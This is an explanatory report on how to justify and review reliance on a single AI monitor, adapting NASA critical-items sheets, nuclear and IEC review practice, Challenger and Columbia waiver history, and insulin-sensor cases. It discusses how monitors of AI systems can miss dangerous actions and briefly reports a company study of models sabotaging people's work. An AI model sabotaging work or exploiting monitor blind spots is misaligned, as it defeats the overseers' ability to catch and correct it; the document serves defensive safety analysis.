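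Another *Critical Items List (CIL) Sheet* of the same date covers a valve that supplied helium to flush hydrogen out of a shroud around the fuel connection. If the valve stuck shut, the gas detection system could reveal the problem and staff would halt fuelling. This sheet does name an action, but it lists the timeframe as varying, so nobody can check whether staff would act soon enough. The action also relies on the gas detection system, which has critical items of its own. The valve's sheet doesn't show this, so an analyst should note when a safeguard is itself on the critical items list.

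The *EMU Critical Items List* (2002), which covers NASA's spacesuits, has separate entries for time available and time required. One sheet describes a failure much like that of a sole monitor. Losing the signal from an oxygen pressure sensor could shut down the suit's warning system and display. That alone would not hurt the astronaut, but the astronaut could die if the oxygen or ventilation flow then also failed.

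For a different failure of the same sensor, the *EMU Critical Items List* states that no crew response was possible and no training specifically covered it. Similarly, the *SRB Critical Items List* (Hoskins and Finnegan, 2001) gives a reaction time of "seconds" for a pair of fuel valves on the Shuttle's boosters and marks operational use as not applicable. Entries like these make it harder to justify keeping an item, but they are safer than claiming a backup that nobody could use.

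### Questions NASA's form leaves out

An engineer can fill in all five of NASA's headings with evidence that a part is well made and never explain why there is only one of it. *Reliability Critical Items List* (2019), a US defence specification for a document that contractors deliver, closes this gap. For each single point of failure, the contractor has to give:

- the reason for not removing or mitigating it;
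- the effect on the mission of leaving it in place;
- the probability that it will fail;
- how practicable it would be to add redundancy;
- recommended options for eliminating or mitigating it.

The last two entries require the contractor to name the alternatives, which makes it hard to dismiss redundancy in a single sentence. For crewed spacecraft, NASA also expects program managers and technical authorities to agree on how feasible a backup of a different design would be.

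The defence list includes some items regardless of what would happen if they failed, such as new technology with little reliability data and parts that only one manufacturer makes. Many AI monitors would qualify on both grounds.

European space projects follow *Critical-item control* (2008), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization. It requires a list that gives each item's risks, cause, criticality and control activities, with a due date and a status of "open" or "closed". NASA's sheet has no due date, so an entry like the "TBD" for the gas detector can stay unfinished.

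ECSS also provides two example forms, and the one for identifying an item has fields for whether it is a single-point failure, whether its failure is detectable, and the "propagation time". The standard does not define this last term, but it appears to mean how long the failure takes to cause harm. That would make it close to the time available, whereas NASA's timeframe is part of the time required. A sheet for an AI monitor needs both, because neither alone shows whether a person can act in time.

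The other form records the control measures the project has adopted, including operational procedures and in-flight detection, and the reason for keeping the item. ECSS requires this reason in the closing documents, once the customer has agreed that the design will not change. NASA recommends writing it much earlier and using it to plan development, tests and inspections. Starting early suits AI monitors better, since the owner may need months to collect test cases and run drills.

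ECSS adds that an item deserves particular attention if procedures control its risk. A monitor whose only backup is a person is one such item.

### Filling in the sheet for an AI monitor

NASA's entries can be adapted as follows:

| NASA's entry | What to write for an AI monitor |
|---|---|
| Item | The supplier, the model and its exact version, any prompt, and the sensors or data it reads |
| Function | The dangerous behaviour it has to detect and the response it triggers |
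| Failure mode and causes | A miss, with causes such as a frozen input, an outage or an unfamiliar case |
| Effect and criticality | The worst harm, assuming the AI system has already done something dangerous |
| Design | The thresholds, the operating limits, and everything the monitor shares with the AI system |
| Test | The test set: where the cases came from, how many there are of each type, and how many the monitor missed |
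| Inspection | The log review: who compares the monitor's log with an independent record, and how often |
| Failure history | Known misses in tests and in service, with the number of demands |
| Operational use | The human backup: cue, action, time required, time available and drill record |
| No equivalent | The update policy: who may change the model, prompt or thresholds, and which tests they must then repeat |

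For a trained model, the test entry has to carry most of the argument, and the design entry mainly sets limits on use.

Inspecting a model also differs from visually inspecting a seal, because reading the model's parameters will not show whether it has begun to miss overdoses. Reviewing the monitor's log helps only if the reviewer can compare it with another record, because the log contains no alarm for a missed overdose. The reviewer should also confirm that the version in service is the one the testers used.

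If the case cites a record of no monitor failures, it should also state how many dangerous commands the monitor had to catch. The water plant is more likely than not to go a year without a dangerous command, and such a year doesn't show whether the monitor would catch one.

Known misses should include unresolved doubts. The Presidential Commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger collected the documents on the booster joint that failed. They include the joint's entry on the critical items list, the waiver of its redundancy requirement, and earlier memos in which NASA staff questioned the joint's redundancy and urged a redesign. An entry for unresolved objections makes the people approving a sheet more likely to see such doubts.

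### How the sheet fits into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support directly.

The water plant's main claim might be that its AI controller will cause less than one overdose in 500 years. Three smaller claims would support it:

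- The controller commands a dangerous dose no more than once every two years.
- The monitor misses no more than 2% of those commands.
- The operator fails to stop no more than 19% of the overdoses that the monitor misses.

Multiplying these gives 0.0019 overdoses a year, or about one every 530 years. The 19% is the earlier estimate for an operator with an independent cue, assuming that one in ten misses has a cause that also misleads the operator.

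The sheet provides evidence for the claims about the monitor and the operator. The safety case needs other evidence for the controller's error rate, and a hazard analysis that covers combinations of failures and deliberate attacks. It also has to explain why the plant uses an AI controller at all.

The two documents have to state the same conditions of use. If the safety case allows the controller to run at night but the human backup works only by day, the argument does not hold at night.

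The sheet also helps correct a bias in safety cases, because people arguing that a plant is safe can easily collect only the evidence that supports them. An analyst filling in the sheet has to start from a scenario in which an overdose is already in the tank and the monitor has done nothing.

### A completed sheet for the water plant

Suppose the plant's monitor is a trained model. Before filling in the sheet, the owner gives the monitor a chlorine sensor that the controller does not use. If the monitor and controller shared a sensor, the owner would have to list every overdose caused by a low reading as a known miss.

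The question about redundancy is harder to answer because the plant could install the flow-based check, so the owner asks to keep the single monitor only until that check is ready.

NASA managers once made a similar decision about access platforms in the Vehicle Assembly Building, after a study found that many had hinges that might fail. NASA reports that managers saw the risk in the critical items sheets and accepted interim controls while starting on a permanent fix.

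All the details below are invented, and the main figures come from the earlier calculations.

| Entry | Water plant, 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Item | Dose monitor: trained model, version 3.2, with its own chlorine sensor |
| Function | Detect a dangerous chlorine dose and force the fixed dose |
| Criticality | 1S, by analogy with NASA's category for hazard monitors |
| Failure mode | The monitor acts too late or not at all |
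| Causes | Hidden hardware failure; low reading from its sensor; overdose that the model does not recognise |
| Effect | Overdosed water leaves the tank after 40 minutes |
| Probability | 0.5 dangerous commands a year × 2% missed = 0.01 unprotected events a year |
| Design | Trips at a danger score of 0.8; separate computer and power supply; losing its signal forces the fixed dose |
| Test | No misses in 326 different overdoses, 163 sudden and 163 slow; full hardware test every three months |
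| Inspection | Each week an engineer compares the log with the operator's gauge readings and checks the version |
| Failure history | No misses in service, but only one real demand so far; version 3.1 missed two slow overdoses in tests, so version 3.2 had a completely new test set |
| Known gaps | Low reading from the monitor's own sensor; no tests in water below 4°C |
| Human backup | Operator reads a separate gauge every 10 minutes and shuts off the pump if it shows more than 4 mg/L |
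| Time | 24 minutes required + 14 minutes' margin = 38 minutes; 40 minutes available |
| Drill record | Slowest day crew responded in 14 minutes; operators noticed 29 of 29 unannounced false overdoses |
| Remaining risk | 0.001 overdoses a year, or 0.0019 if one miss in ten also misleads the operator |
| Effect on service | Less precise dosing at night, when the backup is too slow and the plant uses the fixed dose |
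| Why there is no second check | The flow-based check is practicable; installation is due by 31 March 2027 |
| Conditions of use | Day shift only; flow no higher than 250 cubic metres an hour; water at 4°C or above; fixed dose whenever the monitor is offline, bypassed or under repair |
| Update policy | Any change to the model, threshold or controller ends permission until the owner has repeated the tests and recalculated the time available |
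| Unresolved objection | The shift supervisor doubts that operators will keep to 10-minute readings on busy days |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or immediately after any miss, failed drill or breach of the conditions |

The owner tested 163 overdoses of each type because nobody knows what share of real ones will be slow. Each set is large enough to support the 2% limit by itself, so the limit holds for any mixture of the two types, but not for a third type that nobody has thought of.

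The flow limit ensures that the human backup has enough time to act. If water takes 40 minutes to pass through the tank at 250 cubic metres an hour, it takes about 33 minutes at 300. The backup needs 38 minutes, including its margin, so a flow above about 263 would leave too little time. An operations manager who raised the flow by 10% on a hot day would have no reason to think of the monitor unless the limit was written down.

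The operator's failure rate of one in ten is the least certain figure, because the 29 false overdoses tested only whether operators notice a high reading. The supervisor's objection adds to the doubt, since the 40 minutes are too short to allow for a skipped reading.

The sheet also limits exposure to the risk because it expires after six months. At 0.001 overdoses a year, the chance of one in that time is about 1 in 2,000. The owner could not use that figure to justify renewing the sheet every six months, because the risk would add up. The sheet still needs approval from someone with the authority to accept the risk.

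### A weak version of the same sheet

Here are some entries that an owner in a hurry might write for the same plant:

| Entry | Weak version | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Item | "Dose monitor, latest version" | The supplier can replace the tested model without anyone at the plant noticing |
| Test | "149 overdoses, no misses, so the miss rate is below 2%" | Unrepresentative data: 140 of the cases were sudden and only nine were slow |
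| Failure history | "No misses in a year of service" | There may have been no demands |
| Human backup | "An experienced operator will respond to the alarm within 10 minutes" | Untested: nobody has timed the response, and no alarm sounds when the monitor misses an overdose |
| Remaining risk | "0.001 overdoses a year" | The calculation relies on the faulty test and backup entries |
| Why there is no second check | "A second monitor would cost too much" | Cost is the only reason, and the owner gives no price and considers no cheaper option |
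| Conditions of use | "Normal operation" | Staff cannot tell when they have left the permitted range |
| Expiry | "None" | The permission continues after the model, the water and the staff have changed |

The weak sheet claims the same risk as the completed one, so a manager who compares only the final figures would see no difference. Its evidence supports a much worse figure. If half of real overdoses are slow, the tests support only the 14% limit worked out earlier, and an operator who waits for the monitor's alarm adds no protection:

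0.5 × 0.14 × 1 = 0.07 overdoses a year

That is one overdose about every 14 years, or 70 times the risk on the sheet. The monitor may be better than this, but the owner has no evidence that it is.

Cost can be a legitimate part of the case if the owner compares the price of a second monitor with the unprotected events it would prevent, and explains why the cheaper flow-based check would not be enough.

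The owner can repair some of the faults in an afternoon by writing down the model's version and the flow limit. To match the completed sheet's test evidence, the owner must test another 23 sudden overdoses and 154 slow ones, all different and all on the version in service. The human backup will take longest, because the plant has to install a separate gauge, time the crews and then run unannounced false overdoses for about seven months.

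## Reviewing the case and keeping it under review

A strong sheet can be told from a weak one only by a reviewer who checks the evidence, can refuse permission, and reviews the sheet again when something changes. Spaceflight and nuclear power have decades of records on such reviews, including several that failed.

### Three routes to approval

NASA's analysts sent each sheet for Shuttle ground equipment to project management, which decided whether to accept the risk. The sheet and a waiver request then went to the Program Requirements Control Board, a senior body that ruled on departures from Shuttle requirements. NASA says the request identified the failure modes that broke the fail-safe requirement. According to Traves, good evidence of low risk was grounds for a waiver, while an inadequate rationale made the item a candidate for redesign.

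The managers on this route knew the equipment and could pay for a redesign, but they also answered for the Shuttle's budget and schedule.

Nuclear regulation separates those roles. A company that wants to rely on a manual action submits its analysis with a licence application or amendment, and the regulator's staff decide. The NRC tells its staff to examine more closely the actions that matter more to risk or that differ from those they have reviewed recently. Each written finding typically covers what the applicant submitted, how it meets the criterion, and the conclusion. Because reviewers have to explain how the submission meets the criterion, they cannot simply repeat the applicant's claim. Staff can also attach conditions. For example, a plant whose simulator is not ready can run a smaller test first and complete the full one by a fixed date.

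IEC 61508 leaves the choice of assessor to the company but sets a minimum degree of independence. The assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. For hazard analysis, operation and later modifications, the minimum depends on the worst consequence:

| Worst consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A person who did not do the work |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person or department |
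| Several deaths | An independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the more independent one is preferable if the technology is new, the design is complex or there is little experience with similar designs. The minimum independence for assessing the design of the safety equipment depends on the SIL instead. Only SIL 1 performance is claimed for the water plant's monitor, so a colleague who had not worked on it could assess its design. But an overdose could kill several people and the technology is new, so an outside organisation should assess the hazard analysis and the human backup.

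### What a reviewer should ask

The questions below draw on the evidence in earlier sections. Each has an answer that should lead to refusal.

| Question | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|
| Why is there no second check? | The owner considered no alternatives, or cites cost without giving a price |
| How often does the AI system do something dangerous? | The figure is a designer's expectation, and the conclusion depends on it |
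| Who chose the test cases? | The supplier adjusted the monitor using the same cases |
| Is the tested version the one in service? | Nobody at the plant can tell |
| What would alert the operator if the monitor stayed silent? | Every cue depends on the monitor or its sensor |
| Could the slowest crew act in time, with a margin? | The response time is an estimate or an average |
| Who would notice a breach of the conditions of use? | Nobody has that job |
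| What evidence counts against the monitor? | The reviewer finds a miss, failed drill or objection that the sheet omits |
| What will the plant do if permission ends tonight? | It has no acceptable way to keep running or shut down |

The last question matters because a reviewer is under great pressure to renew permission when refusal would cut off a town's water. The water plant can fall back on the fixed dose, so its reviewer can refuse without interrupting the supply.

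### The water plant's sheet under review

Suppose the owner sends the completed sheet to an outside assessor. The sheet assumes 0.5 dangerous commands a year and mentions one real demand so far. If the controller has run for two years, that record matches the assumption exactly, but one event is weak evidence. Even if dangerous commands came 2.4 times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more than one in two years. The record therefore supports only a rate below 2.4 a year at 95% confidence:

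2.4 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0048 overdoses a year

That is about one every 210 years, which does not support the safety case's claim of less than one every 500 years. To support the assumed rate, the controller would have to run for nine and a half years with no more than one dangerous command.

The assessor also follows up the shift supervisor's doubt about the 10-minute readings by comparing the operators' log with the gauge's stored values, and finds that operators skipped 6 of 200 readings on busy days. Each skipped reading makes the backup too slow. A timer could force the fixed dose whenever 11 minutes pass without a reading. This would keep the wait short enough for the backup to work, but the timer would not be a second monitor because it would not detect overdoses. An operator could still type the usual number without looking at the gauge, so someone would have to keep comparing the log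 with the stored values.

The people deciding now have to weigh a chance of about 1 in 420 of an overdose during the six-month permission. They could avoid that risk by running the plant on the fixed dose until the flow-based check is ready. The sheet describes the fixed dose as less precise but puts no value on the precision, so they should send it back because they cannot tell whether the AI controller is worth the risk.

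### The Challenger booster joint

The Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. In 1980 NASA's critical items list rated the joint 1R, because the second ring was supposed to hold if the first leaked. Tests showed that the joint flexed as pressure rose, which could leave the second ring unable to seal. In December 1982 NASA changed the rating to 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the vehicle, and in March 1983 it waived the redundancy requirement.

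Much of the process had worked up to this point. Engineers had recognised that a backup might not work, corrected the list and asked for a waiver. But the waiver had no expiry date, and some paperwork still described the joint as redundant. Hot gas then eroded O-rings on several flights. Traves later cited this erosion as an example of a trend that should prompt an update to an item's failure history.

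In July 1985, after engineers found that gas had burned through the first ring in a nozzle joint, the booster project's manager imposed a launch constraint, which barred the Shuttle from flying until somebody resolved the problem or waived the constraint. The manager waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that Challenger's last flight then went ahead with no record of a waiver, or even of the constraint. A booster joint failed on that flight, on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died.

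NASA could reconsider the joint before every launch, so more frequent reviews would not have helped. Each successful flight made the next waiver look safer, although the erosion showed that the seal was not working as designed.

### The reassessment of the Orbiter's lists

NASA hired McDonnell Douglas in June 1986 to check the Orbiter's critical items independently, and Traves's criticism of the ground rules was part of that work. The assessors analysed 28 subsystems without relying on NASA's results, then compared their findings with NASA's. *Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Assessment Final Report* (Hinsdale, 1988) reports that they identified 10,735 failure modes and 4,513 potential critical items, and disagreed with NASA about critical items 1,693 times.

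| Subsystem | Disagreements | NASA accepted | Assessors withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and tracking | 294 | 101 | 193 |
| Reaction control | 241 | 37 | 204 |
| Main propulsion | 191 | 43 | 148 |
| Robot arm | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| Spacesuits | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Nose wheel steering | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| All 28 subsystems | 1,693 | 304 | 1,389 |

The assessors withdrew 1,389 of their objections, or 82%. Many disagreements came from ambiguous rules about what counts as redundancy, and the assessors sometimes gave way because Rockwell, the Orbiter's builder, had chosen the more severe rating, so a withdrawn objection did not necessarily mean that NASA had dismissed a hazard. The pace of the closures is more worrying. On 9 March 1988, 1,586 disagreements were still open because revised documents had not arrived. The assessors closed all of them by 16 September, about eight a day, and the Shuttle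 returned to flight 13 days later.

Hinsdale considers a stuck autopilot button the most important finding. Crews used the autopilot during re-entry and switched it off before landing. If the button stuck, the Orbiter would try to land itself, which required a microwave landing system on the ground. Without that system, which had been unavailable on four of the previous seven missions, the Orbiter would miss the runway. NASA had given the failure its lowest rating and proposed a workaround for the crew. The assessors objected that the rules did not allow abnormal crew procedures to lower a rating. Rockwell added the failure to its analysis and began developing a software change to bypass a stuck button. The final rating is unclear, because Hinsdale treats the failure as having no backup, while a worksheet in McDonnell Douglas' *Independent Orbiter Assessment CIL Issues Resolution Report*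 (1988) closes the issue at 2/1R, a rating for items with redundancy.

The robot arm is a closer parallel to an AI monitor. The specification required software to stop the arm within 2 feet if it moved without a command. But the arm routinely worked within 2 feet of the Orbiter, its payload or an astronaut. The assessors wanted to raise 69 failure modes to the highest criticality. A control board refused, and the assessors withdrew because they could not prove conclusively that the danger existed.

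That put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The assessors should not have had to prove that the arm would hit someone, because NASA was relying on the software to prevent that. Similarly, a reviewer who doubts an AI monitor should not have to identify an overdose that it will miss.

The worksheets also show how an objection can stall. In December 1987, a board chairman told NASA and Rockwell to work through two nose-wheel failures with the assessors. According to the worksheets for both failures, neither organisation contacted the assessors. One of the failures, a leak in a hydraulic line, later received the highest criticality rating.

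### Rationales that argue one way

A committee of the US National Research Council examined the reassessment twice and found its process acceptable, but it was much more critical of how NASA granted waivers. *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), the committee's report, called these decisions subjective, with few formal or consistent criteria for approval or refusal. NASA based them almost entirely on the retention rationale instead of combining everything it knew about the risk. The committee thought the rationales leaned towards proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. It had found no detailed independent assessment of the rationales.

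An AI monitor's sheet can have the same bias, so a reviewer has to look for objections that the writer left out.

### Columbia and the waivers nobody reread

On 1 February 2003, the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its seven crew members. Foam from the external tank had damaged a wing during launch. The board that investigated the accident counted 4,222 items in the two most severe categories, 1 and 1R, of the critical items list. Of these, 3,233 had waivers. Over 1,160 of the waivers, more than 36%, had not been reviewed by NASA in ten years, so they relied on old evidence about an ageing vehicle.

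The newspaper *Florida Today* reported a different count, 1,672 waivers, about twice as many as when Challenger was lost. It presumably counted a narrower set. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, an article on Space.com, reports that NASA later removed the obsolete waivers. Wayne Hale, then deputy manager of the Shuttle program, said the remaining waivers would keep managers' attention on real problems.

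The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes part of the problem to how safety offices were funded. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and the board found that this was still true in 2003. A 1999 assessment team also reported deficiencies in the system for tracking waivers.

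The board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not ..." board member Stephen Turcotte said in a Flightglobal report by Warwick.

### Manual actions that nobody had approved

US nuclear plants bypassed review in a different way. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC required plants to separate or shield redundant cables, and it reviewed requests for exemptions. Many plants shielded the cables with a material called Thermo-Lag. In the early 1990s, the NRC learned that Thermo-Lag would not resist fire for as long as the rules required, and told plants to upgrade it or comply in another way.

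Several years later, inspectors found that some plants had done neither. They planned to send workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire, and had not asked for an exemption. The NRC told the industry in 2002 that this broke the rules. At a meeting that June, a representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said that the practice was widespread and based on precedent and existing guidance. The representative added that unapproved manual actions had been common even before the problems with Thermo-Lag.

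The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not treat every such action as dangerous. In March 2003 it gave inspectors criteria for judging how serious each violation was. It then began writing criteria for acceptable actions into its regulations, but abandoned the change because plants would still have needed nearly as many exemptions. A notice in June 2006 restated how plants could comply, and the guide with the feasibility and reliability criteria followed in 2007. The NRC warned that an action meeting the criteria might still not comply with the fire rules, because the plant might also need fire detectors and automatic suppression.

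Many of these actions may have been safe, but nobody outside the plants had checked. The same thing could happen with an AI monitor. If a supplier withdraws a faulty second monitor, a manager may ask operators to "keep an eye on things" until a replacement arrives. Unless that request has an end date and goes through review, the plant may end up relying on a single automated monitor without anyone having decided to accept that.

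### What must reopen the case

Traves warned that seemingly minor changes could turn a low-risk item with a good rationale into a high-risk one. For an AI monitor, at least the following events should reopen the case:

| Event | What it undermines | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The measured miss rate | Repeat the full test, with new cases if the supplier has seen the old ones |
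| Threshold change | The balance between misses and false alarms | Rescore the stored results, then confirm on fresh cases |
| Changed inputs, such as a new water source or sensor | The match between test cases and real demands | Add cases from the new conditions and check again for shared parts |
| A miss | The claimed miss rate | Find the cause, correct it and retest |
| A failed drill | The time required | Fix the problem and repeat the drill with every crew |
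| Staff cuts | The assumption that someone is free to act | Recalculate the times and run drills with the new minimum staffing |
| More dangerous commands than expected | The demand rate | Recalculate the remaining risk and investigate the AI system |
| A newly practicable second monitor | The reason for having only one | Install it, or explain why not |

The plant should run on the fixed dose while the case is open. Otherwise the owner has little reason to finish the review quickly.

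Even a single miss can be strong evidence that a monitor is less reliable than testing suggested. Suppose testing put the miss rate at 2%, and the monitor catches the first dangerous command but misses the second. At that rate, it would miss at least one of two commands only about 4% of the time, so it is more likely that the true rate is higher or that the test cases did not resemble real demands than that the miss was bad luck.

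The human backup can also fail if a crew becomes only three minutes slower. Staff cuts can have a similar effect even if the equipment doesn't change, as when Uber reduced its test crews from two people to one.

No incident will prompt a review when a second monitor becomes practicable, so the owner has to schedule a search for alternatives. The case's expiry date is a convenient time for it. Supplier updates are also easy to overlook, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice before any change.

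The NRC wants a similar feedback loop for manual actions, in which problems that staff notice during training or normal work reach both the operations managers and the designers. The plant does not have to report its monitoring results to the agency, but it must keep them on site for inspectors.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes partly automating this work. Software would link each claim in a safety case to the measurements that support it, and flag the claim when those measurements change. At the water plant, it could mark the 2% claim as unsupported when the model version changes. It would not detect a change that nobody had thought to measure, such as operators losing the habit of reading the gauge.

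### Why approval becomes routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and called the pattern behind it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard for judging the next one. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or acting in bad faith. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same reliance on past success at NASA 17 years later.

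Review gets harder as the number of items grows. A board would need 40 working weeks to review the Shuttle's 3,233 waivers at half an hour each. Traves had argued for a fuller list, but at the end of the same project Hinsdale warned that broad assumptions about multiple failures were filling the list with less important items and taking attention away from the serious ones.

Traves suggested a way to meet both aims. A panel of three people, one each from safety, program management and the team responsible for the equipment, would assess every item. Senior managers would know about the low-risk items but not review them in detail, and an item would go back to them if its risk rose. A company with hundreds of AI monitors could do the same, as long as the people sorting the cases are not also responsible for the schedule.

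### Do the remedies work?

An expiry date forces someone to make a decision. Without one, waivers can go unread, as Columbia's did. But the six launch-constraint waivers before Challenger show that people can renew a permission repeatedly without solving the problem. Expiry is more useful if renewal requires new evidence, which for the water plant could mean fresh test cases, a recent drill and an updated search for a second monitor.

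Another remedy is to appoint a reviewer to argue against the case. Experiments on group decisions give this mixed support. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on expert advice alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people who had been told to disagree. The water plant's owner might therefore do better to give the doubtful shift supervisor time to write the opposing case than to assign it to someone who already supports the monitor.

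The best evidence for outside audit comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 473 plants. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. The trial changed all these arrangements together, so it does not show which one mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI monitor. Still, the result supports the Columbia board's concern about who pays for safety work.

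Formal independence does not ensure an adequate review. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of its hazards open. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had not read the underlying reports when it supported signing off the safety case.

Work on reviewing AI safety cases is at an early stage. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI model cannot help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence in the argument, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, to investigate first. This gives reviewers a more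 specific task than expressing general doubt, but nobody has shown that it prevents harm.

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, along with reviews by an internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Both reviews agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk was very low, but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. Publishing those doubts shows readers which parts of the case need work. But the report's main model, Claude Opus 4, had been in use since May, and METR had no authority to withdraw it. The water plant's assessor would have more influence if the controller could not run until the review was complete.

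## Two deployments put to the test: insulin delivery and AI agents

The water plant is invented, but people already rely on similar arrangements. Many people with diabetes wear a pump that adjusts their insulin using readings from a single sensor. Companies also run AI agents that write code and use networks while an automated monitor watches them.

### Insulin delivery with one glucose sensor

A continuous glucose monitor has a thin sensor under the skin that estimates blood glucose every few minutes. In automated insulin delivery, a control program uses these readings to raise, lower or stop the flow of insulin from a pump. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

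The sensor that guides the pump also triggers the alarms. If it reads twice the true value, the program adds insulin because glucose looks high, and the alarm stays silent as the true level falls. Dexcom, one of the main sensor makers, fixes its urgent alarm at 55 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which this sensor would not show until the true level was about 27. The water plant had the same weakness when its controller, both checks and the operator's screen relied on one chlorine sensor.

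These systems also limit how much insulin the program can deliver, reject some implausible readings, and return to a preset rate if readings stop arriving. However, they cannot reliably detect a wrong reading that looks plausible.

Most of the control programs on the market do not use machine learning in the usual sense. Tandem's Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5 predict glucose with equations that describe how the body responds to insulin. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G is built around a feedback formula long used in industrial control. Omnipod 5 and Beta Bionics' iLet adapt to each user's insulin history by following rules that engineers wrote, although companies sometimes call this learning.

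Neural networks are still experimental in insulin delivery. In a 2024 trial at the University of Virginia, 15 adults used a neural network trained to imitate a conventional controller. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time, compared with 87% with the conventional controller. A neural network would make the controller harder to analyse, but the user would still depend on one sensor.

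### How the FDA dropped the confirming finger-prick

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first approved glucose sensors only as a supplement to finger-prick tests. Before taking insulin, users had to confirm the sensor's reading by testing a drop of blood with a meter, but many skipped this step.

In July 2016 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 that the benefits of dosing directly from Dexcom's G5 sensor outweighed the risks. The FDA approved this use in December, after reviewing two studies of 130 people in total. One argument in favour was that people were already dosing this way, and approval would let the manufacturer teach them to do it safely.

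REPLACE-BG, a randomised trial published in 2017, supported the decision. It followed 226 adults with type 1 diabetes for six months. Those who dosed from the sensor alone spent 63% of the time in the target range, compared with 65% for those who also confirmed readings with a meter. But the trial excluded people with a significantly reduced ability to feel low glucose, who would have the most trouble noticing a wrong reading.

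The G5 still needed two finger-pricks a day for calibration, which gave users a regular chance to notice a bad sensor. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre, approved in 2017, and Dexcom's G6, authorised in 2018, were calibrated at the factory. This made the sensors much more convenient, but users no longer had a routine second measurement to check them against.

### What the accuracy rules require

When the FDA authorised the G6, it created a category for sensors that can work with automated insulin pumps. Manufacturers have to compare sensor readings with blood samples measured by an accepted laboratory method. The main limits are:

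| Sensor reading | Share that must be close | Share that must avoid a gross error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

The manufacturer has to support each percentage with 95% confidence. No reading may be below 70 when the true level is above 180, or above 180 when the true level is below 70.

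These requirements are much more specific than anything available for AI monitors, because a laboratory can establish the true glucose level. But they are based on the share of readings that are accurate, and a user's risk also depends on how the errors are distributed across sensors. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 288 a day. If 1% of readings were badly wrong and the errors were spread evenly, each user would get about three bad readings a day, and the program could often recover at the next reading. If instead one sensor in 100 were always badly wrong, the overall share would still be 1%, but that sensor's user could be in serious danger.

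### False readings and failed alarms

In November 2025 Abbott warned US users that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low for long periods. It traced the problem to about 3 million sensors from one production line. Abbott had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide that might be linked to the fault, including 57 in the United States. It also knew of seven deaths that might be linked, all outside the United States.

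A false low reading can lead someone to eat unneeded sugar or skip insulin, and can make an automated pump withhold insulin. The 57 US reports amount to about one for every 53,000 affected sensors, but this is not a miss rate, because some sensors were unused and many failures go unreported. A replacement from the same box is weak protection against this fault, since both sensors may come from the same production line.

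Design changes can also make a sensor worse. In a March 2025 warning letter, the FDA said that Dexcom had changed a sensor component without the required clearance and that the changed sensors were less accurate.

An alarm can fail even when the reading is right. In 2025 Dexcom recalled receivers, the handheld units that display readings, because a faulty speaker might not sound an alert. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. In August 2025 Tandem issued a correction for some t:slim X2 pumps whose speaker wiring could fail. The pump detected the fault and stopped delivering insulin, which was not a safe state for someone who needed it. Tandem had received reports of 700 adverse events and 59 injuries, with no deaths.

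### Symptoms and a meter as the backup

Sensor manufacturers tell users to test their blood with a meter if their symptoms do not match the reading. This backup is independent of the sensor because symptoms such as shaking and sweating come from the body, and the meter measures blood directly.

The user may have little time to act. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, it takes 33 minutes to drop from 120 to 54 mg/dL, the usual threshold for clinically significant low glucose. Sugar takes roughly 15 minutes to work, so the user has about 18 minutes to notice the symptoms, test and eat. Stopping the pump would not be enough, because insulin already under the skin keeps acting for hours.

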